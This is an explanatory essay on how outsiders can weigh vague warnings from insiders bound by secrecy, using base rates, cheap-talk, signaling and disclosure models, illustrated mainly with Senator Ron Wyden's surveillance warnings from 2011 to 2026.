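# What vague public warnings from insiders bound by secrecy can and cannot tell outsiders

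## What a vague warning is and how to weigh one

People who hold secret information sometimes warn the public that something is badly wrong but decline to say what it is. The speaker may be a legislator with access to classified briefings, an engineer at a reactor, an auditor who has just resigned or a researcher at an AI company. The audience cannot see the evidence and usually cannot question the speaker, but must still decide what to believe and sometimes what to do. Economists have studied this kind of decision since at least the 1970s, mostly with examples from job markets, second-hand goods and company accounts, and much of what they found also applies to these warnings.

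A *constrained insider* is someone who knows non-public facts that law, contract or professional duty forbids them to reveal. A *vague warning* is a public alarm that gives no facts specific enough for an outsider to check. The two often go together, but many constrained insiders never say anything, and many vague warnings come from people under no constraint.

Most of the constraints are of five kinds. Classification makes it a crime for officials and contractors to disclose certain government facts, even after they leave the job. Confidentiality clauses in employment contracts cover a company's trade secrets and internal documents, and an employee who breaks one is usually sued rather than prosecuted. A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover public facts as well as opinions. Professional secrecy requires lawyers, auditors and doctors to keep their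 clients' information confidential, and a breach can end a career. Securities law bars people who know price-sensitive facts about a listed company from trading on them or tipping off others.

These constraints restrict speech to different degrees. A person with a security clearance can often legally say "I am alarmed" as long as they reveal no classified facts, so classification tends to produce vague warnings. A non-disparagement term forbids the same sentence if it is about the company, so these terms tend to produce silence, and a person who gives even a vague warning is taking a risk.

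A warning also raises three separate questions: whether the speaker believes it (sincerity), whether the belief rests on facts that outsiders lack (access), and whether those facts are as grave as the speaker thinks (gravity). A rival or an aggrieved former employee may issue a warning without believing it. A sincere insider may have formed the belief from the same newspapers as everyone else, in which case the job title adds no weight to the warning. An insider with real access may have seen one frightening test result but not the follow-up that explained it, because secretive organisations deliberately split information among their staff.

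Evidence on one of these questions rarely helps much with the others. A resignation is some evidence of sincerity, and a seat on the relevant committee is evidence of access. The public usually most wants to know how grave the problem is, but outsiders have little to judge that by beyond the speaker's competence and past record.

### The arithmetic of a single warning

Two numbers settle how far a warning should move someone. The *base rate* is how often the feared problem exists in comparable situations, before anyone hears the warning. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the warning is if the problem is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule joins them, and it is simplest in odds:

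odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Milgrom (1981) starts from this form of the rule in *Good News and Bad News*, an article on how people should revise their beliefs when news arrives.

Suppose the base rate is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and a warning is five times as likely if the problem is real as if it isn't. The warning raises the odds to 5 to 19, a probability of 5/24, or about 21%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 comparable situations, 50 contain the problem. If insiders warn in half of those 50 and in a tenth of the other 950, the public hears 25 true warnings and 95 false ones, so about 21% of the 120 warnings are true.

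So a fairly good warning about a fairly rare problem is still probably wrong, even though it makes the estimated probability of the problem four times as high, at 21%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the action. It may well be enough for an inspection but far too low for a shutdown.

The result is sensitive to both inputs, as a few combinations show.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 20 |
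|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

People who disagree about a warning are often disagreeing about the base rate without noticing. If one person thinks that one secret programme in five breaks the law and another thinks one in a hundred does, they can agree entirely about the speaker and still put the chance that this programme breaks the law at 56% and 5% respectively.

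The likelihood ratio depends as much on false alarms as on true ones. If a speaker would certainly sound the alarm whether or not the problem were real, the likelihood ratio is one. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral, meaning that it leaves a listener's beliefs unchanged, whatever they were. An official who issues the same dire warning before every budget vote is sending a signal close to neutral, even if the official is well informed and sincere.

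### Who chose to speak, and who told them

The 21% figure applies if the outsider had one particular insider in mind before hearing that person's warning. Usually, though, many people knew the facts, and the public hears from whoever was alarmed enough to come forward.

At the same rates, each insider warns with probability 50% if the problem is real and 10% if it is not. If five insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 97% if the problem is real and 41% if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.4 and the probability of a problem to 11%. With twenty insiders, someone will almost certainly speak if the problem is real, but there is also an 88% chance that someone will speak if it is not, so learning that "an insider has raised the alarm" lifts the probability only from 5% to just under 6%. The warning becomes weaker evidence because the expected number of false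 alarms grows with the number of insiders. A large organisation with a one-in-ten rate of mistaken alarm among its staff will nearly always contain someone who is mistakenly alarmed.

That calculation uses only the fact that somebody spoke. If the outsider also knows that nineteen colleagues with the same facts and the same freedom to speak kept quiet, their silence is evidence too. At the rates above, it would all but refute the warning. But those rates are too high for most secret settings, where insiders rarely speak up. If each insider speaks with probability 5% when the problem is real and 1% when it is not, and only one of the twenty speaks, the probability that the problem is real is about 11%. The colleagues' silence is weaker evidence if they had seen less than the person who spoke or had more to lose by speaking.

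The same effect distorts how bad the problem sounds. Milgrom gives the example of companies bidding for drilling rights on land whose oil nobody has yet measured. Even if each company's estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, so winners tend to have overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, and sensible bidders allow for it by bidding less. An audience that hears only the most alarmed of many insiders also tends to hear an overestimate, even if none of the insiders is exaggerating. If twenty people make unbiased estimates of a danger, with independent and normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average about 1.9 standard deviations too high.

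Milgrom points out that winning with a low bid is especially bad news about an item's value, because every other bidder must have put the value even lower. Likewise, if the strongest warning from a large and free-spoken staff is mild, the typical view inside is probably milder.

Outsiders can also go wrong by counting repeated warnings as independent ones. If three insiders warn independently and each warning has a likelihood ratio of five, the combined ratio is 125, which raises the probability from a 5% base rate to 87%. If all three are repeating one colleague's story, the second and third warnings add no evidence to the first, and the probability rises only to 21%.

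Even a small chance that the three reports share a source greatly weakens them as evidence. Suppose that chance is one in ten. If the problem is not real, the chance of three false reports is one in a thousand when the sources are independent, but one in ten when all three repeat the same rumour. If the reports are false, they therefore most likely came from a shared source, and the probability that the problem is real is 44%. At even odds of a shared source, it falls to 25%, hardly better than with one report. Finding out who told whom can be more useful than finding another person who gives the same warning.

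### Why speakers are vague even when nothing is secret

The theory of *cheap talk* offers a well-known reason to resist the thought that a vague warning must have something behind it that the speaker is not allowed to say. Cheap talk is any statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the audience cannot check.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something and a listener who acts on what the speaker reports, where the two want somewhat different things. Their main result is that the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

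In the simplest version, the severity of a hidden problem lies anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. The speaker knows the severity. The public does not, and picks a level of response that it wants to match the severity. The speaker wants a response that is higher than the severity by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each side's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. This bias need not be dishonourable, since the speaker may simply care more about safety than the public does.

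Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the public takes precise numbers at face value. A speaker who knows the severity is 0.5 wants a response of 0.6, so reports 0.6. If the public understands this, it will subtract 0.1 from every report. The speaker will then add 0.2, and precise numbers will soon mean nothing.

A speaker can still credibly convey rough categories, because exaggerating would mean moving up a whole category and overshooting the response they want. At *b* = 0.1, the speaker can credibly say only whether the severity is below or above 0.3. The public responds to each message with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who knows that the severity is 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. Honesty gets a response 0.15 away from that and exaggeration gets one 0.35 away, so the speaker does better to be honest. The line falls at 0.3 because a speaker who knows that the severity is 0.3 wants a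 response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, derives the general rule from this condition of indifference at each boundary. If the boundaries are a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, they satisfy

aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

which means that each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* = 0.1 and two ranges, the lengths must be L and L + 0.4, and since they add up to 1, L is 0.3. Three ranges would need lengths of L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which already exceed 1, so two is the most that this speaker can manage. A speaker whose interests lie closer to the public's does better: at *b* = 0.05 there is room for three ranges, with lines at about 0.13 and 0.47, and at *b* = 0.01 there is room for seven. At *b* = 0.25 the lower of two ranges shrinks to zero length. From there on the speaker can convey nothing, and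 a sensible public ignores whatever it hears.

So differing interests produce vagueness even where no secrecy rule applies. An insider who has extensive secret evidence but is legally barred from sharing it will give a vague warning, and so will an activist with no secrets and a moderate bias. Because vagueness is about equally likely in both cases, it is neutral in Milgrom's sense and does not show that a secret exists. The remark "I wish I could tell you more" doesn't show it either, since it is also cheap talk.

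In the model, messages also get vaguer towards the alarming end, where each one covers a wider range of problems. A speaker with a bias of 0.1 sends the same message for a problem of 0.35 as for one of 0.95. This is a fair description of many public warnings, which tell the audience that the matter is not trivial but not whether it is a moderate failing or a disaster.

Vague talk can still be informative. In *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), when *b* = 0.1, one crude distinction, honestly drawn, reduces the public's uncertainty by 63%, from 100/1200 with no message to 37/1200, measured as the variance of the severity. But that is the best case, because it assumes that the speaker and the public both understand where the line falls, and there is always another stable outcome in which the speaker babbles and nobody listens.

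The cut-off at 0.25 also assumes a single clear message sent one way. Blume and colleagues found that a little random garbling can improve communication. If one message in 126 arrives scrambled, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 can sustain three categories, and the public ends up slightly better informed despite the errors. With enough noise, some communication becomes possible for biases between 0.25 and 0.5. This works because a listener who suspects an error pulls every response towards the average, which for low reports is the direction the speaker wants. The exact limits therefore depend on the set-up, but the link between divergent interests and coarse messages is more robust.

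Real audiences seldom know a speaker's bias, which makes some messages harder to believe than others. Jiang describes work by Morgan and Stocken on stock analysts who may or may not want to talk a share price up. Investors can believe such an analyst's bad news but not the good news, because an analyst who wanted to mislead them would have no reason to send bad news. Conversely, a person suspected of alarmism is hardest to believe when giving a warning and quite easy to believe when reporting that a particular fear was unfounded. By the same logic, a warning counts for more when it comes from someone who benefits from reassuring people, such as a company's own head of sales.

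### What an expensive warning adds

If making a claim requires no sacrifice, a speaker can try to back it with one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) provides the model for this in its account of why employers pay more to workers with degrees.

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Workers can acquire education, which in this example does not make them more productive. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will skip the education if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, and the more productive workers will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2, and education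 then separates the two groups perfectly.

The sorting breaks down if the threshold is outside that band. At 0.8 both groups get the education, because the requirement is low enough for the weaker workers to gain by meeting it. At 2.5 neither group does, because even the better workers would lose by it. A signal can therefore fail by demanding too much as well as too little, so an insider's refusal to sacrifice a career over a warning doesn't show that the warning is insincere.

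The scheme depends on what Spence calls the critical assumption, that the signal costs more for the people it is meant to screen out. For a warning, a *costly signal* is therefore an act that is much more costly for someone who does not believe the message than for someone who does. A resignation that costs a believer and a pretender the same salary, however large, separates them only if something else differs, for example if the believer already finds the work unbearable (Spence counts psychic costs) or expects events to confirm the warning. A person who was about to be dismissed gives up very little by resigning in protest, and a person with a book contract may come out ahead. The same test applies to equity that a departing AI researcher forfeits.

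Spence also explains why some speakers don't need such gestures. Job applicants are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so they rely on costly signals instead. When a legislator has given public warnings for fifteen years, the audience can check how the earlier ones turned out.

Spence also distinguishes signals, which a person can choose to alter, from indices, which are observable traits that the person cannot alter. An insider's past positions are closer to indices, because someone giving a warning can no longer change whether they sat on the committee or ran the laboratory. These positions help an outsider judge what the speaker could have seen, but not whether the speaker is sincere.

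Even a perfect costly signal shows only that the speaker is sincere, which may raise the probability of a real problem only modestly. In the first example, suppose that 38 of the 95 false warnings came from people who did not believe what they were saying and 57 from people who were honestly mistaken, and that all 25 true warnings came from believers. If the signal requires a sacrifice that deters every pretender but no believer, 25 true warnings and 57 false ones remain, and the probability of a real problem rises from 21% to 30%. The outsider should still think the speaker more likely wrong than right, because most of the false warnings were honest mistakes.

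### What to make of the missing details

In the models discussed so far, the speaker could say anything, true or false. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with models of *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, because the audience can check whatever they show. These models support a surprisingly strong conclusion about what silence means.

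Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a box of apples. The seller knows how many apples the box holds, from 0 to 100, and the buyer can count them afterwards and enforce the label. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. Every seller except the one with the empty box gains by disclosing, so the buyer always learns the number. Milgrom proves the same result for a salesman who may report or conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. In every reasonable equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, so the salesman leaves out nothing that matters. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*,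 observed that most theories of disclosure predict full disclosure wherever credible announcements are possible.

The same reasoning applies to an insider who is free to publish the evidence but says only that "something is badly wrong". The insider wants the audience to think the matter is grave, so the worst case for the insider is that the evidence is weak. As with the apples, the audience should assume that the undisclosed evidence is as weak as the warning's wording allows. Similarly, if an organisation could publish reassuring test results without any downside and does not, its audience should suspect that the results are bad.

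The argument applies only to claims that can be checked, as Grossman takes care to say. A doctor who announces "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" has disclosed nothing, because the statement is not detailed enough for anyone to verify. Most vague warnings have the same problem. Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A lawyer who cannot prove skill in advance can offer to take a small fee if the case is lost and a large one if it is won. An insider can do something similar by tying the warning to an event that everyone will be able to see. For instance, the insider could predict that an independent inspection within two years will find a serious fault, and accept a real penalty if it does not. This protects the secret and at least lets the audience learn later whether to listen next time.

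The argument also needs the audience to know that the speaker has the facts and could show them. Milgrom points out that his proof depends on a buyer who can detect concealment, and he leaves open the case where the buyer cannot. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings. One is that shareholders cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from a manager who has nothing to disclose. Managers with bad news can then pass for managers with no news, and shareholders can no longer infer the worst from silence. A speaker who has the facts but is not allowed to show them creates the same uncertainty.

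Suppose 100 insiders each know of a problem, and the gravity of these problems is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each insider wants the public to take the matter as seriously as possible. If all of them are free to publish, those with grave facts publish first. Those with middling facts then publish to avoid being grouped with those who stay silent, and eventually the public takes silence about the details to mean a gravity of 0.

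Now suppose a secrecy rule gags 25 of them, picked without regard to gravity, and the public can't tell which. Of the 75 who are free, the 50 whose facts are graver than 1/3 publish them, and the other 25 give only vague warnings. The public then hears 50 vague warnings. Half come from gagged insiders, whose facts have an average gravity of 1/2, and half from people hiding weak facts, whose average is 1/6. The average over all 50 is 1/3, so the public should assign a vague warning a gravity of 1/3. This arrangement is stable because free insiders with facts graver than 1/3 do better by publishing them, and those with weaker facts do better by staying vague.

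In general, if a share *p* of insiders is gagged, the public should rate a warning without details at √p / (1 + √p). This rating is 0 when no one is gagged, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.49 when 90% are. It never passes 0.5, which is the average for all insiders and what the public would have assumed anyway.

Secrecy can excuse a warning's lack of detail, but the lack of detail is not evidence that the hidden facts are worse than usual. It would be evidence only if secrecy rules silenced people with grave facts more often than people with trivial ones. Classification does not reliably do this, because governments classify a fact according to the harm its release would do, whether or not it shows wrongdoing. A submarine's location can be very harmful to release and show no wrongdoing, and an abuse of power can be embarrassing to reveal without harming national security.

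An outsider can often find evidence of whether an insider is really bound by secrecy, because committee memberships are public, professional rules are in print, and severance contracts sometimes leak or surface in court. If the insider can point to a specific rule, that removes the worst explanation for the missing details, which remains open if they could lawfully publish and have chosen not to. The same check applies to the accused organisation. "We cannot comment" is a good excuse when a statute forbids comment, but a poor one when the only obstacle is the organisation's own policy.

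## Senator Wyden's warnings about secret surveillance, 2011 to 2026

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, has sat since 2001 on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American spy agencies and learns many of their secrets. Since at least 2011 he has warned the public about some of these secrets without describing them. Journalists call these warnings "the Wyden siren", and some say that none has been a false alarm. That claim is worth testing because nobody doubts Wyden's access to secrets and some of the warnings are old enough for the facts to have come out.

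### What a committee member may say

Senators who read a classified document can't declassify it themselves, because that power belongs to the president and the agencies. But under Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, the committee can vote to publish classified information. The president then has five days to object, and the full Senate settles any dispute. A single senator therefore needs a majority of the committee to use this procedure. Spencer Ackerman, a national security reporter, writes in Forever Wars' *Ron Wyden Only Talks Like This When The Spies Do Something Real Bad* that Wyden is often alone on the committee.

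Wyden could in principle read a secret aloud on the Senate floor. The Constitution's speech or debate clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there, as The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* explains. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and nobody prosecuted him. But the Senate can punish its members and even expel them, and Ackerman expects that Wyden would at least lose the committee seat. He would then also lose access to secrets he might want to warn about later.

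Within the rules, he can still question officials in open hearings, ask agencies to declassify documents and write classified letters for other cleared people to read. He can also talk about how the government interprets a law, as long as he does not describe what it does under that interpretation. Ackerman credits this last technique for the best-known warning.

### The Patriot Act, 2011 to 2013

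In 2011 Congress renewed expiring parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. Wyden and another Democratic senator, Mark Udall, objected that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the act. In an interview with Ackerman, Wyden described "a gap between what the public thinks the law says" and what the government secretly thought it said. Ackerman asked whether the problem was Section 215, which let federal investigators demand customer records from businesses. Wyden would say only that he was "extremely interested in reforming" that provision.

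The warning was less vague than it sounded. It named a statute and strongly hinted at a section. It also claimed that officials had given the text a meaning ordinary readers would not find in it, a claim that documents could later confirm or refute. It gave no clue to what the agencies were doing.

Wyden's next disclosure, in 2012, concerned a different law and had official permission. The government allowed him to reveal that some surveillance had "circumvented the spirit" of the law (Kravets 2013, *Surveillance Court's Opinions Must Remain Secret, Feds Say*) and had violated the Constitution at least once. At the time, the Justice Department was telling a judge that releasing the court opinion behind that statement could cause "exceptionally grave" damage to national security. The government released a redacted version of the opinion in August 2013. It showed that the National Security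 Agency (NSA) had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year.

At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". A question like this can help an insider bound by secrecy alert the public, because an official who could truthfully say no would do so, and a refusal to answer therefore suggests that the answer is yes. It fails if the official answers falsely, as Clapper did, because Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so.

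Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large number of secret documents. One of the first they published was a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the order was part of a programme that covered all the major telephone companies and had run in secret for nearly a decade. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government had secretly interpreted Section 215 to mean that the entire country's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations because some of them might turn out to be relevant.

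Clapper later called his answer "clearly erroneous". In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Weeks later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation describes as a response to Snowden's disclosures. Wyden was right that a secret interpretation of the law existed, and the court agreed that it did not fit the text. But two years of warnings had not revealed the programme. Ackerman, who had interviewed Wyden, understood the interview only after seeing the Snowden documents, which he reported on for The Guardian.

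### The warnings of 2026

Wyden's first warning of 2026 was also the vaguest. On 4 February he sent CIA director John Ratcliffe a classified letter and an unclassified note of two sentences. His office published the note in *Wyden Expresses "Deep Concerns about CIA Activities" in Classified Letter* (2026). In it, Wyden alerted Ratcliffe to the classified letter, "in which I express deep concerns about CIA activities", and thanked him for his attention. According to Common Dreams, Wyden explained that this was all he was allowed to say.

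In March, in a long speech opposing Joshua Rudd's nomination to lead the NSA, Wyden warned about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The agencies also picked up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and officials could then search the collected communications for a particular American. Wyden told the Senate that the government relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that "directly affects the privacy rights of Americans", and that successive administrations had refused to declassify it. He said the government also had a secret reading of a 2024 amendment, under which it might compel anyone with access to communications equipment, even a cable repairer, to help it spy.

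In the headline of *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again*, Techdirt said that the public would be "stunned" by what the NSA is doing. In the speech itself, Wyden predicted more narrowly that people "will be stunned that it took so long" to declassify the matter, and that Congress had debated the law with too little information. He was complaining about the delay, and his words leave open how shocking the hidden practice is.

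On 17 March the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that reviews the programme each year, issued a classified opinion. Wyden told colleagues on the Senate floor on 16 April that the court had found "major compliance problems" bearing directly on Americans' constitutional rights, and that the administration was reportedly appealing instead of fixing them (*FISA*, 2026). He treated the secret interpretation as a separate matter. The Director of National Intelligence had by then refused to declassify it, so Wyden had left a classified explanation in a secure room for other senators to read.

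Newspapers had already reported part of what the court found. A 2024 law requires FBI agents to record a reason and get approval for each search for an American's messages, and requires the Justice Department to audit the searches. In 2024 Justice Department overseers discovered that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that bypassed these steps. The department later told the court it had shut the tool down in early 2025. According to newspaper accounts of the new opinion, summarised in the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI had kept using a similar tool, and the NSA and CIA had such tools too.

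Section 702 was about to expire, and on 30 April Wyden at first refused to consent to a 45-day extension. He agreed in return for a letter about the opinion from Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat. In the letter, which *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* reproduces, they told the administration that they expected it to release the opinion within 15 days. By 15 May the administration had released nothing, and in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, Wyden's office accused it of ignoring the request.

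On 3 June, Wyden told colleagues in an open letter that a second classified letter, this one describing the court's findings, was available to them and their cleared staff in the secure room. Section 702 lapsed nine days later. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse of Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to temporarily run the intelligence director's office, so the warnings alone do not explain the lapse. The lapse did not stop the surveillance, since existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027.

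The opinion was still secret in late November. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) found no published version on 22 June, though it noted that such opinions often appear several months after the court issues them. The law gives the government 180 days to release significant opinions, and that period ended on 13 September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported on 24 September that the administration had missed the deadline. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for the text on 24 November.

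### Whether the record is perfect

Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren* calls Wyden's record "essentially perfect" and claims that events have proved him right "every single time". Ackerman calls it "unblemished". The security expert Bruce Schneier is more careful in Schneier on Security's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026), which says only that "we have learned to take Wyden's warnings seriously". The table scores the warnings these writers cite and those of 2026.

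| Warning | What has come out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2011: secret reading of the Patriot Act | Bulk collection of phone records | Confirmed |
| 2012: surveillance broke the Constitution at least once | Court opinion released in 2013 | Confirmed, but officials had cleared the statement |
| 2013: question to Clapper | The same phone-records programme | Confirmed, but the same secret as in 2011 |
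| 2015: secret Justice Department opinion on commercial service agreements | Techdirt cites no later disclosure | Unresolved |
| 2017: intelligence director Dan Coats answered a different question about Section 702 | Techdirt cites no later disclosure | Unresolved |
| 2022: CIA collects data on Americans in bulk | What kind of data is still secret | Unresolved |
| 2022: immigration officers collect money-transfer records in bulk | The agency ended the programme | Confirmed, but the allegation was specific |
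| 2023: governments demand phone notification data from Apple and Google | Apple confirmed the practice | Confirmed, but the allegation was specific |
| February 2026: "deep concerns about CIA activities" | Almost any misconduct would fit | Too vague to score |
| March 2026: secret interpretation of Section 702 | Nothing released | Unresolved |
| April 2026: court found serious problems with Section 702 | Press reports and other senators support part of it | Unresolved |

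Nothing in the table has turned out false, which is to Wyden's credit. But only five of the eleven entries count as confirmed, and they involve four separate secrets. For two of those secrets, Wyden made specific allegations that outsiders could check, and for a third, officials had approved the wording. The Patriot Act warning is therefore the only vague one that later disclosures have fully confirmed. Some of the unresolved entries may also overlap. Wyden has been asking for the release of the secret interpretation "for years", so his 2017 question to Coats may have been about the same interpretation.

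Even four successes out of four would be a short record. Someone whose warnings were right only half the time would get four in a row right about once in 16 tries, and someone right 70% of the time would do so about once in four. The record is good evidence that Wyden doesn't make things up, but it is too short to show whether he is right 75% or 95% of the time, a difference that matters a lot for the CIA letter.

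A record like this would also look unbroken even if some of the warnings were mistaken. A leak or a declassified document can confirm a true warning, but there is often no document to release that would refute a mistaken one, so it stays unresolved indefinitely. Suppose a senator gives ten warnings, five true and five mistaken, and that half of the true ones are eventually confirmed but only one in twenty of the mistaken ones is ever refuted. On average the public will see two or three confirmations, and there is a 77% chance that it will see no refutations, even though half of the warnings were mistaken.

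Ackerman goes further, proposing that the vaguer Wyden is, the worse things are. The scored cases give this rule little support, because the confirmed warnings were all fairly specific about the law or the kind of data involved, and the vaguest warning, the CIA letter, has no score. Ackerman also acknowledges in the same article that nobody outside knows what Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich meant by their 2022 warning about the CIA's bulk collection. It is hard to see how a warning can count towards an unblemished record before anyone knows what it was about.

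When Wyden has said that officials were reading a particular law in a surprising way, the warning has proved to have a real basis, and people who dismissed him in 2011 were wrong. An outsider could therefore reasonably assign a high probability to his March 2026 warning about Section 702, which has the same form, comes from the same position and concerns the same kind of secret. The CIA letter is less like the earlier successful warnings because it does not mention a law, and "activities" could mean a surveillance programme, a foreign operation or an internal personnel matter.

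### Letting opponents check

Wyden's classified letters make his public warnings more credible. Outsiders hear only a general alarm, but every senator can read the details, including those who want Section 702 renewed unchanged. If the details did not support the warning, an opponent could say so without revealing any secrets, and Wyden would lose standing with the colleagues whose votes he needs. A senator who expected the evidence to look weak would do better not to let rivals read it.

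How much this helps depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose cleared opponents who read the file publicly dispute 80% of unfounded claims and 40% of well-founded ones, since they will also attack a true claim that hurts their side. A claim that starts with a 50% chance of being well-founded then falls to 33% if they dispute it and rises to 75% if they keep quiet. Silence is much weaker evidence if they never read the file, and outsiders seldom know who has read it.

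In this case an opponent did speak up during the floor debate of 30 April, when Cotton accused Wyden of a "long-standing practice of distorting highly classified material in public" and warned that there might be consequences while Cotton was chairman. Cotton has access to the same material, so his charge deserves some weight. But secrecy rules bind him too, and his charge was also vague. In the exchange that The Intercept reported, he did not identify a false statement or deny that the court had found problems. He also signed the letter asking for the opinion's release, though he did so to get the extension through.

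Cotton may have had a point about the strength of Wyden's language. On 16 April Wyden spoke of compliance problems "directly related to" constitutional rights, and two weeks later of "serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights". Senator Dick Durbin, another critic of the programme, used a milder word in a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, saying that the ruling found "deficiencies" in searches on Americans. The newspaper accounts describe agents skipping the records and approvals that a statute requires. That breaks the law, but it may or may not violate the Constitution. All these accounts agree that the court found something wrong with the searches, but they differ on how serious it was, and only the ruling's text could settle that.

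The CIA letter got a more helpful response from Warner, whose spokesperson said that he "shares many of the concerns" and had raised them with Ratcliffe. Warner often opposes Wyden on surveillance, and in November he was among the Democrats pressing to renew Section 702, so his agreement is better evidence than a regular ally's would be. It makes it unlikely that Wyden misread a document or was alarmed by something trivial. But both senators rely on what the same agencies tell the same committee, so Warner's agreement is not independent confirmation. A CIA spokesperson called Wyden's unhappiness "ironic" and a "badge of honor", according to Particle.news' *Wyden Issues Public Alarm Over Classified 'Deep Concerns' About CIA Activities*, but offered no rebuttal. Outsiders can't infer much from the lack of a rebuttal, because spy agencies often decline to discuss accusations whether or not they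 are true.

### Two alarms whose content came out quickly

On 14 February 2024 Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, announced that the committee had information about "a serious national security threat". Like Wyden, he let every member of the chamber read the classified details, and he asked President Biden to declassify them. Within hours news organisations reported that the threat was a Russian plan for a nuclear weapon in space that could destroy satellites. The next day the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, but said Russia had not deployed one and nobody was in immediate danger.

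Turner was right that a threat existed, and many people would call it serious. But his urgent public statement gave no details, so people could easily fear an imminent attack when Russia was still developing the weapon. A fellow Republican, Andy Ogles, accused Turner of timing the alarm to help pass aid for Ukraine and renew Section 702. Even if Ogles was right about Turner's motive, the Russian weapon was real.

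The content probably came out so fast because it concerned a foreign government, so the White House lost little by confirming the outline. When Wyden accuses the executive branch, confirming the warning would embarrass the officials who could do so, or their colleagues. Warnings about a government's own conduct will therefore tend to stay unresolved for longer, and a long wait is only weak evidence that they were unfounded.

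The terror alert of August 2004 went wrong in a different way. On 1 August Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, raised the threat level for the financial industry in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. He cited "new and unusually specific" information and named five buildings, including the New York Stock Exchange and the World Bank. Within two days officials acknowledged that al-Qaeda had done much of its scouting of the buildings before September 2001. The government had only recently obtained the files describing the scouting, but most of the information in them was three or four years old. The Democratic convention had ended days before the alert, and critics accused the administration of acting for political reasons.

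The plot was real. British police arrested Dhiren Barot that same week, and in 2006 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder, in a case that included plans against those American buildings. But the public needed to know how old the scouting was to judge the danger, and the first announcement left that out. Ridge had less excuse than Wyden or Turner for leaving out a detail, because he spoke for the branch of government that decides what to declassify. Officials discussed the age of the material two days later, so they could presumably have done so on the first day.

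People may tend to overrate warnings like these. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, reports three experiments on foreign policy judgements. In the first, participants gave more weight to secret information than to public information when recommending a policy. In the second, they rated information as higher quality when the researchers described it as secret. In the third, they thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information.

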